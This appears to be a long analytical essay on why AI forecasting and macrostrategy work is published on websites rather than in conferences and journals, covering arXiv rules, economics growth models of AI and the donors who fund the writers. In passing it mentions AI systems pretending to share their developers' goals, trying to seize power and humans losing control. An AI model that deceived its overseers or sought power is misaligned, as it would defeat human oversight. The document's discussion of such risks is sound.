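ICML has accepted some macrostrategy as position papers. In 2024 it accepted one by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, mostly from the research group Epoch AI, who forecast that AI developers would run out of public human-written training text between 2026 and 2032. In 2025 it accepted one by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that people could permanently lose control of their future without any sudden takeover, as AI gradually replaces them in the economy, culture and government. Kulveit and colleagues had first released a longer version online.

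The 2025 programme also included several papers closer to everyday policy. The *42nd ICML 2025* (2025) page in dblp, a computer-science bibliography, lists one arguing that AI safety researchers should prioritise the future of work and another on what regulators of generative AI can learn from social media.

*AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, a position paper that ICML accepted for 2026, disputes METR's trend. Ge, Bastani and Bastani fit METR's data with an S-shaped curve, which steepens up to a turning point and then levels off. They find that the turning point has already passed, whereas METR had put it far in the future. METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's progress had sped up is evidence against this finding. The authors say they aim only to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not to establish a rigorous forecast of their own.

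A plain timeline would still fit position-paper tracks badly. In its 2026 call, ICML defines a position as a view about "what should be done", and reviewers look for a call to action that makes clear who should take which steps. A forecast such as "AI will probably automate AI research by 2030" doesn't meet that definition because it recommends nothing. The AI Futures Project's November newsletter could become a position paper because it recommends that AI companies pause frontier development. The paper would have to put that recommendation in its title, make a falsifiable case for it and answer credible opponents in a section called "Alternative Views".

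### Rejected, never submitted or without a category

Before 2024, machine-learning venues did not publish this work mainly because they lacked a category for position papers, as ICML more or less acknowledged when it created one in 2024. The lack of a category explains less after that. Authors could now submit recommendations to ICML, and from 2025 to NeurIPS, but Forethought and the AI Futures Project still published mainly on their own sites.

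There is better evidence that authors chose not to submit their work than that venues rejected it. Forethought planned to publish on its own website and arXiv before reviewers could have rejected any of its reports. Speed also mattered, since a conference would have taken months to decide whether to accept a forecast like the AI Futures Project's November update. These authors tend to work for small nonprofits or for themselves, so a conference paper probably helps their careers less than it would help a doctoral student's.

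Rejection is the hardest explanation to assess. NeurIPS rejected more than 90% of the position papers it considered in 2025, so a macrostrategy paper would probably have been rejected there even if reviewers had no objection to the subject. The organisers' totals are not broken down by subject, so they don't show whether macrostrategy papers were rejected more often than others. ICLR posts rejected submissions online with their reviews, so someone could count the macrostrategy papers among them, but even a full count would leave out papers that were never submitted because their authors expected rejection.

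Most of these authors probably never submitted their reports, partly because for years the conferences had no suitable category for them.

### arXiv's new limits

Authors who skip the conferences can still post preprints, but arXiv has made this harder. On 31 October 2025, it announced in *Attention Authors* that its computer-science section would now consider position papers and review articles, which survey earlier research, only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. The Decoder explains that arXiv had never officially accepted either kind of paper, but moderators had let them in at their discretion. Authors can still post ordinary research papers without peer review, including studies of how technology affects society.

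The rule's effect on macrostrategy writing depends on how moderators classify each piece. A timeline model with data and a derivation might count as research. A proposal for regulating AI companies would more likely count as a position paper, and its author would first have to get it accepted by a journal or a conference such as NeurIPS. The same rule applies to professors, but they are more likely to submit their work to journals anyway.

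arXiv blamed a flood of low-effort papers written with AI, and the NeurIPS figures suggest that position papers are especially easy to produce this way. The organisers ran an AI detector on their 2026 submissions, and it flagged every passage in 28.2% of the position papers. In a sample from the track for datasets and evaluations, it did so in only 2.1%. Detectors make mistakes, and NeurIPS used a more cautious version of the test to decide which papers to reject, but the gap is too large to put down to error alone.

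Gault (2026) reports that new arXiv authors have also needed an endorsement from an existing arXiv author since January 2026, whereas an academic email address used to be enough. Most writers outside universities had no such address and already needed an endorsement, so the change mainly affected new academics.

On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each person to two submissions per calendar month in all subjects. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and those to the artificial-intelligence section had grown more than sixfold, according to The Insider.

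The cap applies only to the person who uploads a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to avoid it by having different co-authors submit, which someone who works alone can't do. The Insider reports that rejected papers also count towards the limit, so a single rejection uses up half the month's allowance.

Hardly anyone writes more than two long macrostrategy papers a month, so the cap will rarely affect this field. The 2025 rule matters more, because it bars unreviewed policy arguments from arXiv's computer-science section. Neither rule explains why the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* on a dedicated website, because it did so in April 2025, six months before the first rule.

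## Why economics and policy journals published little of it

Economists can publish before peer review without arXiv, by circulating working papers. These are full drafts that colleagues read, cite and criticise, sometimes for years before a journal prints them. The best-known series belongs to the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation that takes papers only from its affiliated economists and their co-authors. Working papers make the very long delays at economics journals easier to tolerate.

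### Two years to acceptance

Around 1970 the top economics journals usually accepted a paper within six to nine months of submission. By 1999 the average ranged from 13 months at the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* to almost 29 at the *Review of Economic Studies*, as Ellison found in *The Slowdown of the Economics Publishing Process* (2002). Referees had become a little slower, but most of the increase came from journals asking for more and larger revisions. Longer papers and tougher competition for space explained a few months of the slowdown. Ellison could not account for most of the rest and suspected that economists' habits had changed.

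The journals have not sped up since. For 2020, *Publishing Economics* (Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson, 2022) reports an average of 26 months from submission to acceptance at five leading economics journals, and 34 months to publication. Acceptance took an average of 14 months at three leading journals in psychology and political science, and seven at *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. One economics paper in ten took more than four years. These figures exclude any time a paper spent at journals that had already rejected it.

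At that average pace, a forecast submitted in April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared, would be accepted in June 2027 and printed in February 2028. Kokotajlo's dates moved later and then earlier again within 19 months, so referees would have been checking numbers he no longer believed.

Some journals are faster. American Economic Review: Insights, which prints short papers, made 94% of its first decisions in 2024 within three months, though it accepted only about 5% of submissions. Delay is also a weaker explanation for work that doesn't go out of date quickly, such as a general argument about how AI could affect growth. The journals' requirements matter more for that kind of work.

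### What economics journals ask for

Economic theorists set out assumptions about people, firms and technology, derive a result, and show which assumptions it depends on. Referees check the derivation and ask whether the result is new and whether it would still hold if the less important assumptions changed. Theoretical Economics' *Editorial standards* require "a substantial and innovative theoretical component", even in papers that also report data or experiments.

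An empirical paper needs data and, usually, a convincing way to separate cause from coincidence. To find out whether an AI tool makes workers more productive, for instance, an economist might compare staff who received it early with similar staff who received it later. The American Economic Review's *Editorial Policy* also requires authors to supply the data and code that others need to repeat the work, including for simulations.

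A typical AI timeline fits neither description, because it offers no theorem to check and no event yet to measure. The forecaster's sources are also a problem, because under Econometrica's *Editorial Procedures and Policies*, editors judge a paper by what it adds to the published literature. Someone who improves on a model from a LessWrong post would first have to explain to the referees why that model mattered.

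Editors at the *American Economic Review* may also desk-reject a paper (reject it without sending it to referees) because its topic is too narrow or won't interest readers. The American Economic Association put the journal's desk-rejection rate at 39% in 2021.

There is at least one detailed account of rejection in economics. Jakub Growiec, a professor who works on growth theory, wrote a paper with Klaus Prettner on economic growth and the risk of human extinction from AI. In a LessWrong post, which the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) read out in November 2025, Growiec said that conference audiences received the paper well but seven journals desk-rejected it. One was *Futures*, an interdisciplinary journal about the study of the future, whose editors said the topic was outside its scope.

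An eighth journal sent the paper to two referees, who rejected it. Both objected that the probabilities of extinction lacked empirical support. One also found the definitions too abstract and the assumption that people could never reverse an AI takeover too absolute. Growiec answered that nobody can measure how often superhuman AI destroys humanity. He added that the main argument did not need a particular probability, since in most of the cases they modelled even a very small probability of extinction justified spending more on safety.

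Editors tend to agree about a weak or badly aimed paper, so seven desk rejections in a row are more likely than they would be if each journal rejected half of its submissions at random. Random rejection at that rate would give a paper less than a 1% chance of seven in a row. One case can't show whether editors disliked the subject or this paper's treatment of it.

Growiec partly blames a preference for empirical work, but that can't be a general rule, because 35% of the articles that Hadavand and colleagues examined at three top journals were pure theory. The referees specifically wanted evidence for the probabilities. Economists who wrote about the same risks with more success mostly kept such probabilities out of their conclusions.

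### Explosive growth on websites and in journals

Economists have tried, both in journals and elsewhere, to work out whether AI could make the world economy grow many times faster. An early attempt outside journals was Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, written in 1998, when he was a health-policy researcher at Berkeley. It adds machines that can do human jobs to a standard growth model.

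In the simplest version, the growth rate of the economy is

(*a* + *s* × *n* + *c* × *p*) ÷ (1 − *k* − *c*)

where *a* is the growth of general technology, *n* is population growth and *p* is the rate at which computer prices fall. The letters *s*, *c* and *k* measure how much output depends on human labour, computers and other capital. Hanson set *a* at 1%, *n* at 1.5%, *s* at 0.25, *c* at 0.02 and *k* at 0.5, and let computer prices halve every two years, which makes *p* about 35%. The top line comes to about 2.07%, the bottom to 0.48, and growth to 4.3% a year.

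If computers become cheap enough to replace workers, labour's 0.25 moves to computers, so *s* falls to zero and *c* rises to 0.27. The top line becomes about 10.4%, the bottom 0.23, and growth 45% a year. The economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years, because it can now manufacture its workers and they keep getting cheaper. Human wages fall as fast as computer prices, unless people especially value being served by other people. Humans could still grow richer by owning capital.

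Hanson announced the paper on 30 September 1998 on the Extropians mailing list, a discussion group for transhumanists. It never appeared in a journal. Hanson's publication list marks it as neither peer-reviewed nor edited, and reports 69 citations by April 2022. The list doesn't show whether Hanson submitted the paper to a journal, so the lack of journal publication can't be counted as a rejection. In 2020, *Economics Letters* published a later paper by Hanson and Keller Scholl that tested claims of an automation revolution against data on American jobs and found no sign of one so far.

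In the 1998 paper, Hanson also mentioned a projection from long-run growth trends, which gave a median date of about 2025 for the world economy to start doubling every one or two years. That date has passed without such growth. This doesn't weaken the calculation above, which is a model and contains no date.

Tom Davidson, who later modelled the speed of takeoff, returned to the question in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving. He defined explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year and asked how likely it was by 2100. At 30%, the economy would double about every two years and eight months.

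Forecasts of long-run growth depend heavily on how much history one extrapolates. Income per person in the richest economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, which shows no sign of explosive growth. Over 10,000 years, though, growth in world output has sped up a great deal. Davidson argued that one theory explains both patterns. For most of history, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and better ideas raised output again. This loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. If AI could do people's work, more output could again mean more workers, and growth could start to accelerate.

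Davidson weighs several growth models and a long list of objections before he reaches a judgment. His report is 95 pages when printed, whereas the average article in the three journals that Hadavand and colleagues studied was about 29, not counting online appendices. An author could have submitted one of the models as a separate article, but the overall judgment, which was the purpose of the report, would have been much harder to publish in a journal.

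William Nordhaus, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2018, had already approached the question in a way that suited a journal. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015) tested existing data for signs that growth was about to take off. In its model, whether growth takes off depends on how easily computing can substitute for other inputs to production.

If an economy has two equally important inputs, computing and everything else, and computing increases 10,000-fold, the effect on output depends on how easily one input can replace the other. If they are good substitutes (an elasticity of substitution of 2), output rises about 2,550-fold. If they are poor substitutes (an elasticity of 0.5), output doesn't quite double, because the economy soon runs short of everything else.

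With good substitutes, productivity growth should speed up before a takeoff, and the share of income going to the owners of capital should rise towards 100%. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that summarises the tests, explains that productivity growth was in fact slowing. A commenter on the post counted seven tests, of which five failed and two pointed to a singularity more than a century away. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near.

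Nordhaus's tests work well for a gradual change but could miss a sudden one. In Hanson's simplest model, nobody builds machine workers until computers become cheap enough, and growth then jumps. Such an economy would fail the tests until the jump began. The tests would give more warning in Hanson's more realistic version, in which computers take over one job after another.

Nordhaus's paper appeared in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in 2021, more than five years after the working paper. It included a model and tests that readers could repeat with newer data, but no clear probability of a singularity. The same commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum could not tell how likely Nordhaus thought one was before 2100, which a decision-maker would probably want to know first.

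Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, asked what society should do if AI brought both fast growth and a risk of extinction. In the simplest model in *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), society decides how many years to keep running AI. Each year adds 10% to consumption and carries a 1% risk of killing everyone. Society should stop when

*d* × *v* = *g*

where *g* is the growth rate, *d* is the yearly risk and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years' worth of consumption. With these numbers the stopping point is *v* = 10. Jones puts *v* at about 6 today. It rises as people grow richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

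The answer depends on how quickly wellbeing rises with consumption. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, society runs AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2), society stops after four and a half years, is 57% richer and accepts a risk of about 4%. Jones also found that people should accept much more risk if AI could lengthen their lives, since they would lose their lives in either extinction or ordinary death. Bostrom had made a similar point about the person-affecting view in 2003.

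A referee can check all of this without deciding whether AI is dangerous, because the 10% and the 1% are assumptions. Jones doesn't say when such AI will arrive or argue that the true risk is 1%. Growiec and Prettner could have made the same defence, so the way a paper handles its probabilities can't be the whole explanation. Jones was also an established figure writing a 16-page article for a journal of short papers.

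Posting online was also quick. Jones circulated a preliminary draft in September 2023, and the journal published the article in December 2024. Between those dates, TomHoulden (2024) summarised the model for non-economists in *'The AI Dilemma'* on the Effective Altruism Forum and extended it to examine how long society should pause AI. The code behind the pause results contained an error, which Houlden corrected only in August 2025. The corrected results favoured a pause in some cases where the original results had not.

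### Policy journals and institute reports

Scholars of international relations and public policy mostly learn from past events. To find out whether arms-control treaties hold, an international relations scholar compares treaties that states kept with treaties they broke. To judge a regulation, a public-policy researcher compares places that adopted it with places that didn't, or the same place before and after. Referees in these fields ask how an author chose the cases and whether another explanation fits them as well. No state has signed a treaty on superintelligence, so an author writing about one can't answer those questions.

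Authors can avoid this problem by studying an older technology. Jeffrey Ding, who had worked on AI governance at the Future of Humanity Institute, published a 2024 article in *International Studies Quarterly* on how past industrial revolutions changed the balance of power. Ding argued that the countries that gained most were the ones that spread a new technology widely through their economies, rather than the ones that led in inventing it. He applied this lesson to competition between the United States and China over AI. The referees could check the history even if they had no opinion about the future of AI.

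Authors who use historical evidence don't have to publish in a journal, however. In 2021 the historian Waqar Zaidi and the political scientist Allan Dafoe drew lessons for governing powerful technologies from the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. They published their study as a report of the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the Future of Humanity Institute.

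Policy analysts had published outside journals for decades. The RAND Corporation, which began by advising the US Air Force in the 1940s, and the Brookings Institution in Washington both publish long reports under their own names. RAND has reviewers check its reports before release, but it chooses the reviewers and sets the timetable. An official preparing for a vote next month needs an analysis now, in plain language and without a subscription. Unlike young professors, analysts at these institutes do not need journal articles to keep their jobs. A report on AI governance published on its author's own website is therefore much less unusual in policy than a growth model published on a website is in economics.

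Journals have still published some warnings about advanced AI. Besides Bostrom's work in *Global Policy*, the most prominent example is a May 2024 article in *Science* by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and 24 co-authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They warned of large-scale social harm and of losing control of autonomous AI systems, perhaps irreversibly. They asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics, and asked governments to prepare rules that would take effect automatically once AI reached certain abilities.

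*Science* ran the article in its Policy Forum, a section for short policy commentaries. A month earlier, the same section had carried a proposal by Michael Cohen and colleagues, including Bengio, to stop developers from building certain AI agents that plan far ahead and that nobody could safely test. Both articles could be short because they argued for precautions and did not have to defend a date. Their authors' reputations must have helped too. Even so, Bengio and colleagues had put a first version online in October 2023, just before the British government's summit on AI safety and seven months before the journal published the article.

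### Economists and transformative AI since 2024

Economists now write much more about transformative AI, their usual term for AI that would change the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. They disagree about how large the effect will be. Daron Acemoglu, another Nobel prizewinner, estimated in the journal *Economic Policy* in 2025 that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy where AI would soon be worth using, about 4.6%, by the average cost savings there, about 14%. Referees can check both inputs against existing studies. But the savings were measured on AI tools from a few years ago, so the estimate is a poor guide to what much more capable systems would do.

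The NBER has also supported work on more radical possibilities. In 2025 it invited economists to write chapters for a volume on the economics of transformative AI. Jones has since calculated how much society should spend on reducing the risk of extinction from AI, and concluded that even people who care only about themselves should want it to spend more than it does now.

Jones and Christopher Tonetti have also argued that growth will be held back by "weak links", tasks that AI can't yet do and that the rest of production depends on. This is the case of poor substitutes again, where 10,000 times as much computing less than doubles output. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) reports that their model puts output only 4% higher by 2040, with no detectable growth explosion until after 2100. Coey thinks these bottlenecks are the main reason economists and AI optimists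 disagree. Hanson's model has much weaker bottlenecks. When he left people with a few jobs that machines could not take, worth 5% of output, the economy still doubled every 27 months. The dispute is therefore partly about which tasks AI will remain unable to do and partly about how much the rest of the economy depends on them.

Coey's essay, published on a personal website, answered a paper by academic economists. "Capital in the 22nd Century", a newsletter essay published in December 2025 by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, instead drew replies from other economists, who also wrote in newsletters and blog posts. The essay discussed Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth tends to pile up in fewer and fewer hands. Trammell and Patel thought this was wrong about the past, because owners of machines have always needed workers, but would become right once AI and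 robots could replace workers entirely. They concluded that governments would then have to tax capital heavily, probably in coordination with one another, to prevent extreme inequality.

Blogs have not consistently been ahead of economists on these questions. Hanson's unreviewed model came 17 years before Nordhaus's working paper, but that paper came almost six years before Davidson's report.

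## Who pays for the work, and how money affects where it appears

Hanson wrote his 1998 growth model while working as a health-policy researcher. Many people who write about the future of AI outside universities now do it full-time and live on donations. Most of the money comes from a few very rich people and the advisers who help them give it away. These donors rarely ask whether a journal has accepted the work, which may help explain why so much of it appears on websites.

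### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Davidson wrote his report on explosive growth for it before the name change. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises other wealthy donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Manifund, an online grants platform, gives individual experts, called regrantors, budgets to grant as they see fit. The Long-Term Future Fund specialised in small grants to individuals and new projects.

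| Funder | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | about $400 million | 2025 |
| Longview Philanthropy | over $60 million | 2025 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.3 million | 2025 round |
| Manifund | about $6 million | 2025 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | just under $35 million | 2017 to 2026 |

The figures for Coefficient, Longview and Manifund come from the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum whose author calls many of its numbers best guesses. Some money appears in the table twice because funders often give through one another. The digest also projects that Coefficient will give about $1 billion to AI safety in 2026.

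Only a small part of this money pays for macrostrategy or forecasting. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $2,035,000 for the AI Futures Project, $103,000 for Forethought and $60,000 for the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, which supports Bostrom's work. These three amounts make up about 6% of the round. The fund also recommended $750,000 for the forecasting site Metaculus and $1,311,000 for Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong. Tallinn's money supports both some of the writers and one of the main places where this writing appears.

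Some grants pay for blogging more directly. In June 2025 a Manifund regrantor gave $10,000 to a fellowship for AI bloggers run by the magazine *Asterisk*. According to Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors*, Matt Putz funded a post giving a "shallow overview" of AI safety while he was a grantmaker at Coefficient.

The Long-Term Future Fund is closing after making more than 820 grants, which averaged about $43,000. Its parent organisation, EA Funds, is replacing it with a Transformative AI Fund, which supports forecasting, among other subjects, and will typically make grants of less than $150,000. The new fund started with only about $1 million.

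Readers pay for some of the work too, though a writer with paid subscribers may not depend on them. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) says that anonymous donors allow him to write his blog full-time. He welcomes paid subscriptions partly because they lift his morale and help the blog in Substack's rankings, but he tells readers that he doesn't need their money.

### How Forethought won a grant

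In late 2025 Forethought reported on its Manifund page that it had raised $5.2 million in the previous twelve months. According to Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), it could already cover its basic budget until mid-December 2026. That budget was $4.1 million for 2026, enough for about 13 full-time staff. Forethought wanted another $3.9 million to grow to about 16 staff and keep operating until June 2027.

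Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a Manifund regrantor, asked Forethought to apply. In its application, Forethought said it had published more than 20 research papers in its first year, but it didn't say that a journal had accepted any of them. It cited its influence as evidence of success: 80,000 Hours had used its research in ranking the world's most pressing problems, staff at AI companies were taking its advice, and an interview with one of its leaders had 140,000 views on YouTube. It also included testimonials from Kokotajlo, Zach Freitas-Groff of Longview, and Joe Carlsmith, a former adviser at Open Philanthropy.

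Nanda gave Forethought $200,000, and four other regrantors brought the total to $365,000. Manifund publishes its regrantors' reasons, and Nanda wrote that he had "not personally engaged much" with Forethought's work. But he knew that important people at Anthropic and DeepMind thought highly of it, and Open Philanthropy and Longview had both said positive things when he asked. He also thought the team was extremely capable and that this kind of work had a fantastic track record. A smaller reason was that he had found no better use for the rest of his budget.

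Nanda asked whether Forethought deserved money, and people can sensibly answer yes without having checked any of its models. A journal editor also relies on other people's opinions, but referees have at least read the paper. Nanda's reasons are good evidence that well-informed people valued Forethought, but much weaker evidence that its conclusions were right.

Donors can also rely on judgments that are already second-hand. If Nanda trusts Longview and the next donor trusts Nanda, Longview's favourable opinion counts twice. Manifund sees this as an advantage of publishing the reasons for grants. It believes, for example, that early comments from two regrantors helped the research group Timaeus raise more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

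About ten months after Nanda's grant, a commenter called Serhat posted a more searching criticism of Forethought's research on the same page. Serhat pointed out that the paper on a software intelligence explosion estimates returns to computer vision research at 0.8 to 2.4, a range that spans the threshold between an explosion and a slowdown. Serhat also objected that the paper measures research effort by counting researchers, and asked what independently verifiable result would show that Forethought's work was succeeding. A competent referee would probably have raised the technical points before publication.

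*AI safety grant donor forecasts*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, considers one possible test: whether, by December 2028, at least two official documents from governments or leading AI companies will cite new Forethought research as a basis for action. FutureSearch calls this very demanding because official institutions rarely credit outside think tanks. The test would also again measure influence rather than correctness, since a government can act on a mistaken paper.

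Nobody can trace Nanda's $200,000 to a particular report. Forethought asked for "fairly unrestricted support", and its head warned donors that the research was a high-variance bet and might change direction. It planned to hire at least three more researchers to work on subjects such as what character AI systems should have, how to prevent AI-assisted coups, and whether people could strike deals with AIs that might otherwise try to seize power.

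Coefficient, the largest funder, recommended Forethought to other donors, but its own main donors, Tuna and Moskovitz, didn't fund it. Their foundation, Good Ventures, decided that Forethought didn't fit its preferences. The head of Forethought said he couldn't speak to Good Ventures' reasons.

### Grants and the incentive to publish in journals

A young academic needs journal articles to get a permanent job. The people who make the appointment may not know the candidate's subject well, so they rely on the judgment of journal editors and reviewers. A writer who lives on grants has to convince a few grantmakers and their advisers. Many of them read the forums and newsletters, so a post there reaches them the same day. On this account, donors remove the main reason for putting up with the delay of journal publication, without pushing anyone away from journals.

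The terms of two essay prizes fit this explanation well. In September 2022 Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, who ran the Future Fund, offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that changed their assumptions about AI (*Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*). The fund gave away money from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Entrants had three months to publish something new. They could post it, or a link to it, on the Effective Altruism Forum, LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum, or they could publish it elsewhere, such as on arXiv or their own blog, and the fund would cross-post it.

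Beckstead and the other organisers did not promise to read every entry. They expected that a winning essay would probably get a lot of positive attention, or a recommendation from someone they trusted, before they engaged with it seriously. Anyone who waited for a journal's decision would almost certainly have missed the deadline.

Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a similar contest with $225,000 in prizes. It strongly encouraged entrants to post their essays on the forums and warned that the judges would find it harder to engage with anything over 5,000 words. Two-thirds of the score depended on whether an essay changed a judge's beliefs about when AI would arrive or how dangerous it would be, and the other third on whether it clarified concepts. Entrants therefore had to tell the judges something they hadn't already taken into account, whereas a paper submitted to an economics journal is judged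 on what it adds to the published literature.

Ordinary grants usually let recipients choose where to publish. The Survival and Flourishing Fund labelled most of its 2025 recommendations "general support", which doesn't commit the recipient to any venue. The same round included $548,000 for METR, which published its time measurements at NeurIPS, and money for research groups at Cornell and the University of Toronto. A group can therefore rely partly on these donations and still seek peer review.

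The habit of publishing online is also older than most of the funders, so their grants can't have created it. Hanson announced his growth model on a mailing list in 1998, and *Overcoming Bias* began in 2006. Good Ventures started in 2011, the Long-Term Future Fund in 2017, Longview in 2018 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2019. Their grants probably allowed more people to make a living from writing online.

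Mowshowitz gives the clearest first-hand account of such an effect. He says his blog exists because he received generous and "essentially unconditional" support to be a public intellectual. He feels no pressure to make his work easy for outsiders to assess in order to keep the money. In academic science, by contrast, he thinks that constantly having to justify oneself to funders does huge damage.

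Mowshowitz's account supports only part of the explanation. The money let him write full-time outside a university, but he doesn't have to keep persuading funders that he deserves it. Forethought fits the explanation better, because it already had a year's budget and was asking for more. But neither Mowshowitz nor Forethought says that a grant made them give up on journals. The prizes steered essays towards forums, and donations paid for at least one full-time blog. The claim that grants have replaced academic incentives across the field is plausible, but it rests mostly on what grant-funded writers would have reason to do.

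### Whether writers defer to their funders

Writers who depend on a few donors might adopt those donors' opinions or avoid criticising them. The Future Fund's organisers themselves conceded that entrants to its prize competition could reasonably doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit that the spending had been a mistake. They therefore arranged for a panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting near-term events, to review some entries. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly refused an entrant one of the largest prizes, the entrant could still receive $200,000.

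Essays could win prizes for either raising or lowering Beckstead's estimate of the risk from AI. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control at 15% if someone developed human-level AI by 2070. An essay that moved this figure down to 7% or up to 35% would earn $500,000, and one that moved it below 3% or above 75% would earn $1.5 million. But FTX went bankrupt before the contest closed. Beckstead, who had left the fund by then, wrote that entrants were very unlikely to get any money.

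*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists six essays that won cash prizes, out of 135 entries. At least four of the six argued against short timelines or against a common reason for alarm. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow shared a first prize of $50,000 for arguing that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. David Wheaton won $37,500 for estimating a less than 1% chance that an AI would by default pretend to share its developers' goals.

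Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risk, which Schukraft called the best recent challenge to the funder's view of AI. Open Philanthropy had already recommended grants worth $6.3 million for the institute's future research. So a critic could earn substantial money from the field's largest funder. But contest entrants had little to lose, while someone whose salary depends on next year's grant may feel less free to criticise the funder.

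The judges also disagreed with each other, so entrants had no single opinion to copy. The judges' estimates of the chance of human-level AI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, and their estimates of the chance of catastrophe, if such AI arrived by 2070, ranged from about 5% to about 50%. Open Philanthropy kept the judges' names secret so that entrants couldn't tailor their work to one judge's beliefs.

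Donors can influence the field through whom they choose to fund. The head of Forethought wrote that its work was so unusual that it mostly had to look for "highly-aligned private donors". Mowshowitz tells his readers not to fund an organisation that advocates what they consider bad policy. This is reasonable advice for a donor, but if most donors follow it, the views those donors share will get more money and more full-time writers. This influence is harder to detect than censorship because no writer has to change what they write.

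Some writers criticise funders openly. Mowshowitz warns that money given to large foundations "will often get captured", and he has complained about the Survival and Flourishing Fund while evaluating grants for it. But his donors are anonymous, so readers can't check whether he criticises them less. The AI Futures Project has paid outsiders for finding faults in its models. None of these accounts describes a donor who withdrew money because of a writer's conclusions, though neither donors nor writers would have much reason to publicise that.

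### Writers who help give the money away

Several people who write about AI's future also decide who gets grants. The Future Fund's four-person team (2022) included Will MacAskill, now one of Forethought's leaders, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had written on growth and existential risk. Manifund (2025) gave Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project a grantmaking budget of at least $100,000. Freitas-Groff, who endorsed Forethought on behalf of Longview, had won $37,500 in Open Philanthropy's contest.

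Mowshowitz has evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in four rounds. Each evaluator estimates how much good the first dollars to an applicant would do and how quickly the value of further dollars falls. Tallinn decides how much weight to give each evaluator, and software turns these judgments into recommended grants. Mowshowitz says Tallinn set the fund up largely so that he could tell people he didn't control the decisions, because otherwise anyone he talked to might be trying to raise money.

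Evaluators have little time to investigate each application. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the fund expected evaluators to spend about 30 hours on the 2026 round, which had more than 200 applications, so each would get less than nine minutes. He regularly spends more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more, and still feels short of time. An evaluator who already follows the field can make better use of nine minutes than a newcomer could, but is also more likely to know the applicants.

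He also publishes advice for other donors. In 2025 he rated the AI Futures Project as a high-confidence choice, but said it did not need more money at the time. His top recommendation was Lightcone Infrastructure, and he disclosed that he had sat on the board of its former parent organisation and that LessWrong carries his writing. The three evaluators in his part of the 2025 round recommended only $26,000 of Lightcone's $1.3 million, so there is no sign in the published figures that he used his position to favour it.

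In 2026 Mowshowitz agreed to evaluate grants for Lightcone Commons, a new platform that lets many donors use the same process. Evaluators receive 2% of the money that donors give on their advice. The first round was expected to distribute about $20 million, so the evaluators would share up to $400,000. He worried that this could harm his "epistemic environment", because people who want a grant have a reason to tell him what he wants to hear. He said he had not seen this happen at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. At Thanksgiving he said he was grateful that people trusted him to distribute "remarkably large amounts of money".

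### Anthropic's share listing

Donors and applicants expect much more money soon. Anthropic's shares began trading at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report from November 2026. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. But many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so the listing has so far affected plans more than donations.

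Some of those plans came before the listing. EA Funds designed its new fund around the expectation that a lot of money would soon arrive, and Mowshowitz gave the same reason for promoting Lightcone Commons. Even earlier, about a year before the listing, Nanda explained his grant to Forethought and mentioned likely donations from Anthropic employees as a minor reason to spend his budget instead of waiting for a better opportunity.

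Some of the field's funding already comes from shares in AI companies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and in 2025 he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit from it personally. If Anthropic's staff become major donors, more of the people who judge the company's conduct will depend on money from its shares. Groups that want frontier development to pause, such as the AI Futures Project, may then have to raise money from people whose wealth depends on that development continuing.

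## Research organisations that publish on their own websites

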